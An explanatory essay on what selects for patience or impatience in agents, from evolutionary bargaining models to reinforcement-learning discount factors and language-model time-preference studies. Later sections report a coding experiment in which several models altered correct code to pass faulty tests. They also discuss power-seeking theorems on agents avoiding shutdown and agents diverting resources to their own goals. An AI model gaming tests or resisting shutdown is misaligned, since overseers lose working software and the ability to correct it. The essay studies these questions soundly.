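The impatient farmer sows too little, so it loses a sixteenth of a bushel in every round. But it hands over 1.5 bushels less than a patient farmer whenever it meets a sheriff, because delayed punishment hardly deters it. The impatient farmer therefore does better on average if it meets a sheriff in more than one round in 24.

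How often that happens depends on how well sheriffs do. Sheriffs multiply when patient farmers are common, because patient farmers are easy to extort. Impatient farmers then spread. With only these two types of farmer, the population settles at one sheriff for every 23 farmers, and about 99% of the farmers are impatient. If farmers can have any discount factor between 0 and 1, their discount factor settles at about 0.59, and sheriffs make up about 9% of the population.

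Sheriffs evolve in the opposite direction, towards patience. A patient sheriff spends more on punishment and collects more, so patient sheriffs replace impatient ones. Levine and colleagues point out that the reverse would produce the most wheat, because patient farmers would sow the right amount and sheriffs who cared nothing for the future would waste nothing on punishment.

#### What the result needs

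Impatient farmers can do better than patient ones only if sheriffs can tell them apart. Otherwise, sheriffs would make the same demand of everyone. Patient farmers respond to any given demand in whatever way gets them the most wheat in total, so impatient farmers could never do better. Levine and colleagues prove that the same holds more generally in games of this kind, when the patient type's preferences match evolutionary success.

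*Evolving to the Impatience Trap* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the paper, explains how sheriffs could know how patient farmers are. Sheriffs see how much a farmer sowed only at the end of its life. The amount reveals how patient the farmer was, and its children inherit that patience. An impatient farmer therefore harms itself by sowing too little but protects its children, because sheriffs will demand less from them.

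The timing is meant to rule out mimicry. The 2011 version accepts that "the patient can mimic an impatient", and that a farmer might do so if sheriffs were watching during its life. In the example, a patient farmer could sow a sixteenth of a bushel instead of a quarter. It would lose a sixteenth of a bushel per round and save 1.5 bushels with each sheriff it fooled, so faking impatience would benefit it in exactly the same conditions as real impatience. Sheriffs would presumably realise this, and might test a farmer by demanding more.

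The farmers also give full weight to their own later meals but none to their children's. A farmer that cared as much about its descendants' wheat as its own would have reason to sow less for their sake. So the game shows how selection can penalise patience within a lifetime, but it is weaker evidence that selection penalises agents whose aims span generations.

The threat must also be delayed, since impatience is no defence against immediate punishment. In bargaining over a cake, by contrast, patience was a strength because the delay postponed a reward. Sheriffs also have to be useful. In the version with many types of farmer, Levine and colleagues prove that a stable mixed population exists if a sheriff's protection adds enough to the harvest, which in this example means more than one bushel.

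Similarly, a model of how OPEC's members divide their profits gives more to impatient members. Suppose any member can grab 10 coins once by cheating, after which the cartel collapses and the cheater gets nothing more. A member with a discount factor of 0.9 will stay loyal for 1 coin a period, because that stream is worth 10 coins to it. A member with a factor of 0.5 needs 5 coins a period. If the other members know this and want to keep both in the cartel, they must pay the impatient one five times as much as the patient one.

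The same sensitivity to later consequences makes patient agents better partners. In *Patience predicts cooperative synergy*, Espín, Correa and Ruiz-Villaverde (2019) had 96 business students in Granada solve economics problems alone and then in groups, mostly of three, that competed for bonus marks. Groups with more patient members improved more on their members' individual scores. The study is small and shows only a correlation, but it suggests that competition between groups can reward patience within them. Visible patience probably helps an agent when more of the people it meets want to work with it than threaten it, and hurts when more want to threaten it.

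### When savings attract thieves

The sheriff's demand doesn't depend on how much the farmer has grown, but ordinary theft and taxation usually depend on how much there is to take. If thieves or tax collectors take the same share of every agent's wealth each year, the effect is the same as a lower return, so the patient agent takes just as long to overtake the impatient one. But if wealth earns 5% a year, the patient agent gets richer only if the thieves or tax collectors take less than 4%. If they take 6%, the patient agent's 100 coins shrink to 37 over fifty years, while the impatient agent's shrink to 5.

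Losses may also rise faster than wealth, because a large hoard attracts more thieves. Suppose an agent with 100 coins loses 1 a year, one with 200 loses 4 and one with 400 loses 16. At 200 coins, each extra coin raises yearly losses by 0.04 coins, which cuts the return on that coin from 5% to 1%. The patient agent stops saving at that point, much as it would under a progressive tax, but the impatient agent still runs its own wealth down.

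For impatience to win, the losses have to fall on savers in particular. Suppose thieves leave alone anyone who spends at least 5% of their wealth a year, perhaps because big spenders have grateful neighbours, and take a share x from everyone else. If the patient agent keeps spending only 1%, it falls behind the impatient agent once x is above 4%. If the impatient agent is itself the thief, and treats the loot as a yearly windfall, the ratio of its wealth to the patient agent's approaches

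x / (0.04 − x)

so it ends up the richer of the two if x is above 2%.

The patient agent can avoid these losses by also spending 5% a year. By its own weights, a constant 5 coins a year scores 161. If it goes on spending 1%, its consumption starts at 1 coin and grows at 4% − x, for a score of (0.04 − x)/0.01². Spending 5% is therefore better once x is above about 2.4%, well before theft cancels all of its growth. If it switches at that point, it keeps pace with the impatient agent from then on. A patient agent can also steal if stealing is profitable, and in the game of farmers and sheriffs the extortionists became *more* patient.

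Losses like these change what patient agents do, but those agents can start saving again if the thieves go away. Killing the agents has a more lasting effect. Suppose a hundred patient savers don't foresee that raiders may kill them and take everything, and each saver faces a 6% annual hazard of this happening. After a century, the expected number of survivors is about a quarter of one, and there is a 78% chance that none are left. If none are left, patient saving would not resume even if property became perfectly safe, until patience arose again by mutation or arrived from elsewhere.

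Flexible agents can avoid this by keeping their storehouses empty if the raiders look for full ones, but not if the raiders look for patience itself and can recognise it.

### Poor agents with good investments

Poor people often appear to discount steeply, and one common explanation is that their lives are more dangerous. *Time is money* (Mell, Baumard and André, 2019) argues that danger explains only part of it. The paper cites data from 53 countries in which people discounted rewards by 46% over one year, although the average yearly risk of death was about 0.15%.

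In their model, an individual can put each resource it gets into reproduction or into its own capital, which includes its body, shelter and skills. Capital makes the individual more productive, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. The best strategy is to put everything into capital at first and then switch entirely to reproduction.

A resource that arrives late can't be put to work in the meantime. If an individual with capital w produces p(w) a year, and its risk of death doesn't depend on w, selection favours a discount rate of

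p′(w) while it is growing, where p′(w) is the extra yearly output from one more unit of capital

m after it stops growing, where m is its yearly mortality rate

It stops growing when the two are equal. Mortality doesn't affect the rate before then, because an individual that dies before reproducing leaves no offspring, whether or not it received the resource.

For example, suppose output is 0.4 × √w and mortality is 2% a year. An individual with 1 unit of capital should discount at 20% a year, and one with 25 units at 4%. Both stop growing at 100 units, where the rate has fallen to 2%. Getting there takes 45 years from 1 unit and 25 years from 25 units.

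None of this requires a positive pure discount rate. The poor individual wants the resource early so that it can invest it, and an agent with no time preference would want the same. The impatient saver, by contrast, wants its coins early to spend them.

Mell and colleagues also find that poverty can make individuals *more* patient. If the environment offers few ways to improve one's condition, extra capital achieves little and people lose little by waiting. Steep discounting should be most common where people start with almost nothing but have good opportunities. This may be why one study they cite found steeper discounting in countries with faster economic growth. However, their model also predicts that people who start life richer will have children earlier, which isn't generally true of humans.

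Du Buisson de Courson (2026), in *The desperation threshold*, objects that such explanations work only for people who expect their situation to improve. Someone who needs to eat today will still need to eat in September. He assumes instead that well-being drops sharply when resources fall below what basic needs require, and that the future is more uncertain than the present. A person at the threshold knows that an extra coin could determine whether they meet their basic needs now. Later, they may be well above the threshold or hopelessly below it, and the coin will matter less either way.

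His model has two periods, and random shocks make resources in the later period √2 times as uncertain as in the earlier one. If staying above the threshold matters far more than anything else, a person at the threshold will give up as much as 1.41 coins later for 1 coin sooner. This preference reverses at about 1.2 standard deviations above the threshold, using the standard deviation of resources in the earlier period. At two standard deviations, a coin sooner is worth only about half a coin later, because the person is probably safe for now but may not be later. Rich people are far enough from the threshold to be indifferent.

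The model's predictions for people far below the threshold depend on what falling below it does. If it ends any chance of a future, as starvation might, the model predicts extreme impatience. If it only makes the present miserable, and extra resources can't help until the person recovers, the model predicts extreme patience.

The evidence on poverty and discounting is mixed. Du Buisson de Courson cites a review that found robust causal evidence for only one effect of poverty on decisions, a steeper discount rate. Ruggeri and colleagues tested 13,629 people in 61 countries and found that lower-income groups did not differ significantly from the rest, although inequality and wider financial conditions correlated with people's choices. Income may be a poor measure of the variables in the models, which are how much capital someone has and how close they are to being unable to meet their needs.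 Du Buisson de Courson knows of no data supporting the prediction that the middle class is more patient than the rich, and the Danish study of patience and wealth suggests the opposite.

Deprivation might still select for an impatient preference in creatures that can't work out when to hurry. Most animals don't reason backwards from distant goals, so selection may have given some of them an urge to take food at once instead of a long-term aim that would justify doing so. The urge would persist for a while after conditions improved. Mell and colleagues assume more flexible individuals, who adjust their discounting to the capital they have.

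### Which conditions penalise patience?

The table compares agents under each condition by which tend to end up with more wealth or more descendants. The middle column covers having a low pure discount rate, for an agent that understands its situation and can adapt to it. The last column covers saving and waiting, whatever the agent's reasons.

| Condition | Patient preference | Patient behaviour |
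|---|---|---|
| Secure property and equal returns | Favoured | Favoured |
| A hazard that could end the contest for everyone | Favoured while the contest lasts | Favoured while it lasts, though all agents have less reason to save |
| A race that both agents can enter at once | Neutral, or favoured if the prize lasts and nobody can sell it | Penalised |
| Too little wealth to survive on the return | Neutral | Neutral, since the agent has nothing to save |
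| Risk of death before reproducing again | Neutral | Penalised |
| Theft or tax that takes the same share from everyone | Favoured | Favoured, though above 4% a year even the patient agent gets poorer |
| Theft aimed at those who save | Neutral | Penalised if the extra loss is above 4% a year, or 2% if the impatient agent gets the loot |
| Little capital but good ways to invest it | Neutral | Waiting for resources penalised, investing them favoured |
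| Bargaining in which delay postpones a reward | Favoured if the opponent can see it | Favoured |
| Delayed threats from others who can recognise inherited patience | Penalised | Investing favoured, giving in to threats penalised |

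## What sets the discount rate of an agent that is designed or trained?

Saving and reproduction can take centuries to change which discount rates are common. An artificial agent gets its discount rate from its makers' choices and its training, and people can copy the agent as often as they like. Patient agents could therefore become common simply because people find them useful.

### The discount factor in training

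Many artificial agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. It usually learns to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a discount factor that the designer picks. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective planning horizon. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. If each step lasts a day, an agent with γ = 0.99 gives a reward a year away less than 3% of the weight of one today.

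Designers often pick a γ below 1 even when they value later rewards as much as earlier ones. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) describes a task where the aim is to maximize total reward, with every step counting equally. A standard learning algorithm did worse with γ above 0.99, even though a higher γ was closer to that aim. The paper proposes keeping γ low and changing the rewards, so that an agent trained to care mostly about the near future also does well over the whole task. At γ = 0.99, this raised the average score from about 3,200 to 3,400.

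A trained agent need not share the discount factor that its designer used. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes what is rewarded in training from what the trained system pursues, if it pursues anything. For example, an agent trained only on ten-minute games never has to choose between a reward this year and one next year, so its training leaves open how it would choose.

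An agent's behaviour can also be a poor guide to its discount factor. Martin and Jhala (2022), in *Dynamic Discounting in Decision-Making*, trained agents to play capture-the-flag, with a tiny reward for each step spent holding the flag and a large one for bringing it back to base. Some agents used a discounting formula labelled geometric in the paper, and others used one labelled exponential. The geometric agents held the flag about twice as long and brought it back less often, so Martin and Jhala describe them as impulsive. But under the settings listed in the paper, the geometric agents discounted delayed rewards far less than the exponential agents did. The geometric formula multiplies a reward's weight by 0.95 or 0.99 for each step of delay, and the exponential formula multiplies it by less than 0.4.

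### Short horizons and inaccurate models

An agent that plans ahead needs a model of what its actions will lead to. If the model is inaccurate, the agent may do better by planning over a shorter horizon than the one its designer cares about.

Suppose a robot can take 40 coins now or follow one of many twenty-step routes to 100 coins. Each step carries a 7% risk of losing the prize, so every route yields about 23 coins on average. The robot has tried each route only a few times, and it prefers the one where it has been luckiest. From those trials, it estimates that the risk on that route is 1% a step and that the route yields about 82 coins on average. If the robot doesn't discount, it takes the route and gets about 23 coins on average. If it plans with γ = 0.95, it values the route at about 29 coins and takes the 40 instead. But if the risk on that route really were 1% a step, planning with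 γ = 0.95 would leave the robot with about 42 fewer coins on average.

Nan Jiang and colleagues analysed this trade-off in 2015. As *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recounts, they proved a limit on how much an agent can lose by planning with an estimated model and a lower discount factor. Let H be the horizon that the designer cares about and h the shorter one that the agent plans with, both calculated as 1/(1 − γ). If rewards lie between 0 and R, and the agent has tried each action n times in each situation, its loss is very probably no more than

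R × [(H − h) + 2h² × √(L/2n)]

The first term is the cost of ignoring distant rewards. The second is the cost of errors in the model, where L grows with the logarithm of the number of plans that might turn out to be best. If we treat L as fixed, the total is smallest when

h = √(2n/L) / 4

so four times as much data doubles the best planning horizon, until it reaches H.

Because this is a worst-case limit, it doesn't give designers a horizon to use in practice, but later experiments show the same trend. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting* reports that intermediate discount factors work best, and that the best value rises as the model becomes more accurate. *POMRL* (2022) finds that correct prior knowledge lengthens the best horizon, just as extra data does.

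Planning over too short a horizon can also hurt performance. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) tests agents that value information for its own sake as well as for the rewards it leads to. At γ = 0.9, they stopped gathering information too early on two tasks and did no better than agents that valued only rewards. At γ = 0.99, they succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points on one task and 22 on the other.

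As agents' models of the world improve, they should therefore have less reason to use short planning horizons, and may look more patient even if what they want hasn't changed. But the horizon stops growing at H, which can be any length. It may also stop earlier, because looking further ahead eventually stops helping. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) describes such a limit for an operator deciding when to charge and discharge a battery. Even with perfect forecasts, profit stops rising once the operator looks far enough ahead.

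Better prediction doesn't always allow longer planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a model on a navigation task. The version that best predicted the next step was the worst of the three at long-range planning. But the versions also differed in how much of the past they could see, and with only three of them, the paper can't separate that effect from the effect of prediction accuracy.

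### What language models choose

Researchers can test how language models discount the future by asking them the same questions about money now or later that psychologists ask people. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 in one to sixty months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now, and from that how much weight it gave to money at that date. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Larger models tended to discount more hyperbolically. The main analysis leaves out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve.

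Mazeika and colleagues infer that larger models "place considerable weight on future value", but a hyperbolic discount curve can still be very steep. A hyperbolic discounter that gives a reward one year away half its weight gives a reward five years away 17%, while an exponential discounter at 5% a year gives it 78%. The hyperbolic discounter gives more weight than the exponential one only to rewards more than about 90 years away, and the test covered only five years.

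*EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum after one month to five years. Their choices implied interest rates from 3.8% a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most models were consistent, and giving the user a name made almost no difference. These rates may be weak evidence of the models' own patience, because they are close to what a user might earn by investing, and a financial adviser with no time preference could give the same answers.

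Two other studies used the Kirby questionnaire, a set of 27 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. Researchers assume that a reward D days away keeps 1/(1 + kD) of its value, and estimate k from the answers. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested seven recent models, and *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) tested small Qwen models. The table converts all the results into the value today of $100 received in six months.

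| Who chose | Measured rate | Value today of $100 in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 models, for a user (*EconEvals*) | 3.8% to 11.4% a year | $94 to $98 |
| Seven models (Ozer and Nti) | k of 0.0003 to 0.006 | $48 to $95 |
| Small Qwen models (Rios-Sialer and colleagues) | k below 0.005 | More than $53 |
| Human comparison group (Rios-Sialer and colleagues) | k of about 0.013 | $30 |

The models look more patient than people, but their answers depend heavily on the conversation. When Ozer and Nti told models that they were under pressure, k rose 2.8-fold on average in a fresh conversation, and 12.6-fold when the model had already answered the questionnaire once. Ozer and Nti suggest that a model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025), models built for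 step-by-step reasoning chose later options when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future.

Some models don't seem to have a stable time preference. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that most of the models it tested didn't become steadily more willing to wait as the later reward grew or the delay shrank. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years that only the first option could meet. Their main Qwen model chose the ten-year option about half the time, largely because of the order of the options. Of the 30 models they tested, only leading commercial ones met the deadline at least 95% of the time.

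None of these models receives the money or has to wait for it, so an answer might be advice to the user or a guess at what a person would say, rather than the model's own preference. A better test of a model's goals would be whether it gives up progress on a task now to achieve more later, when nobody has told it to.

Developers may eventually be able to set a model's time preference directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found where the Qwen model's choice between short-term and long-term options forms in its internal activity. They added a fixed pattern to that activity, which made long-term answers about 3.4 times as likely relative to short-term ones. A stronger version of the pattern made the model's writing worse.

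### Patient organisations with short-term agents

Some people expect competition to favour AI agents with long-term goals, whatever their makers prefer. In online discussions, they argue that once AI is more capable than people, an organisation whose agents pursue long-term goals will outperform one where people supply the long-term goals and agents handle only short tasks, because the second has to wait for slower human planners and check more of the work. They add that an agent that cares about next year will also do work that takes longer to bring benefits, like collecting good training data.

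But an organisation can be patient without employing patient agents. In his talk, Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it, using the example of parents who hire a guard to protect their children. The parents care about the children's whole lives, while the guard may care only about this month's pay. An organisation could similarly split a ten-year project into weekly tasks and reward its agents for each week's results.

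This works only if someone can tell which of this week's results will matter in ten years. Suppose one organisation leaves its agents to pursue long-term goals and grows by 20% a year, while another sets its agents weekly tasks, checks their work and grows by 17%. If they start at the same size, the first is about 29% larger after ten years. But it loses that advantage if its agents have different goals from its own and divert three percentage points of growth a year to them. Competition therefore favours long-term agents when checking is expensive and their goals are close to the organisation's. Checking may become harder as agents do more complicated work, though other short-term agents could do some of the checking.

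Ozer and Nti's coding experiment illustrates what can go wrong with short-term targets. They gave agents 20 small programming tasks, each with a test that contradicted the specification. They told the agents to follow the specification, but also that a task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Two Claude models never cheated. The other five models cheated in 65% to 100% of attempts, mostly by changing correct code to satisfy the faulty test. Such code would leave an organisation worse off if it needs its software to work next year. When Ozer and Nti instead told the agents that the specification took priority and that they could report the conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts.

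The experiment is also a reason to be cautious about stated preferences. GPT-5.6 Sol had rejected shortcuts in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas, but it cheated in 103 of 120 attempts at the coding tasks. Ozer and Nti didn't test whether models' answers about money predict how patiently they work.

### Building in impatience

If patient agents tend to end up with most of the resources, makers might want to build impatient ones. Someone in an early online debate about AI safety proposed hard-wiring a steep discount rate into any AI that people build. Such an AI would spend what it earned instead of investing it, so people would still have things it wanted and could influence it through trade. The proposer thought this was necessary because human wishes change, and nobody can program an AI in advance to satisfy wishes people don't have yet.

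Critics replied that a sufficiently powerful AI will achieve its goals whatever its discount rate, so its makers should concentrate on giving it the right ones. An AI that wants people to have what they want can respect their impatience without being impatient itself.

A steep discount rate also doesn't rule out harmful plans that work quickly. Suppose an AI values a reward half as much for each week it has to wait. It would still prefer a three-week plan that multiplied its reward by ten to taking the reward now, because the delayed reward would be worth ten times one-eighth, or 1.25 times, as much to it. And unless every maker agreed to build impatient AIs, those who built patient ones would gain resources at the others' expense. In the proposal's favour, an AI with a steep constant rate would usually not want to lower it.

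Carlsmith worries that good values may lose to "locust-like" ones, and this worry would remain even if makers could give an AI exactly the goals they want. In some contests, such as arms races, an agreement could help everyone because they would all prefer to slow down. He thinks agreements won't work with locust-like agents because they have no wish to slow down. Such an agent might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which makes no sense for anyone who wants to use the galaxy, however patient they are. If burning resources did give an advantage, competition would favour agents that don't want to save.

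Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require preventing people from creating such agents, or at least limiting the agents' growth. He also warns that the control needed to do this could lead to tyranny or stagnation. One commenter on the talk is more optimistic, and sees about an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage in space. If they did, agents with other values could keep what they already held.

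### Discount rates in power-seeking theorems

The best-known theorems about power-seeking in AI, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, mostly don't depend on the discount rate. This is surprising because an agent that wants to be eating apples in a million years might need to gather many resources first, while one that wants to eat the apple in its hand doesn't need to gather any.

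Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a simplified version. An agent moves between states, each with its own reward, and discounts later rewards by γ per step. Its power in a state s is

((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

where V(s) is the discounted total reward from the best plan starting in s, and R(s) is the reward in s itself. The average covers all the reward functions that the agent might have. Suppose the futures open to the agent from one state include a copy of those open from another, apart from the names of the states. If we then reassign the rewards among the states in every possible way, the first state gives more power at least as often as the second does. This holds for any discount factor from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

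The discount rate matters when it takes time to reach the extra options. Suppose an agent can shut down, which pays a fixed reward every period, or walk for ten periods without reward and then settle in one of two rooms, each with its own fixed reward. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two rooms. In four of them, the best reward is in a room, so an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward avoids shutdown. At γ = 0.95, the walk lowers the value of the rooms by 40%, and the agent avoids shutdown in only two. At γ = 0.8, it always shuts down. If it could enter the rooms immediately, it would avoid shutdown in four cases at any discount factor.

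Thorstad points out that Turner and colleagues' discussion of shutdown relies on a result for agents that don't discount the future. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that when the discount factor γ is close to 1, the best plans tend to involve gathering resources in ways that leave other agents worse off. Their claims that matter most for safety are therefore about patient agents.

Thorstad argues that the theorems don't support such strong conclusions. An agent that keeps its options open need not want to disempower anyone, and could use its power to help people or save whales. He also objects to the method of counting reward functions. Suppose the designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but not leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If so,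 designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. But if a sensible agent would see Dreamland as just another form of shutdown, counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

In his 2024 paper, Thorstad adds that the theorems don't account for designers' choices. Even if most possible reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, designers don't pick one at random. The same objection applies to the argument that AIs will be patient because most possible goals extend far into the future.

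However, designers don't fully control what an agent learns. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. He expects capable systems with broad training to make fewer such mistakes. If he is wrong, an agent could also learn a time preference that its designers never chose.
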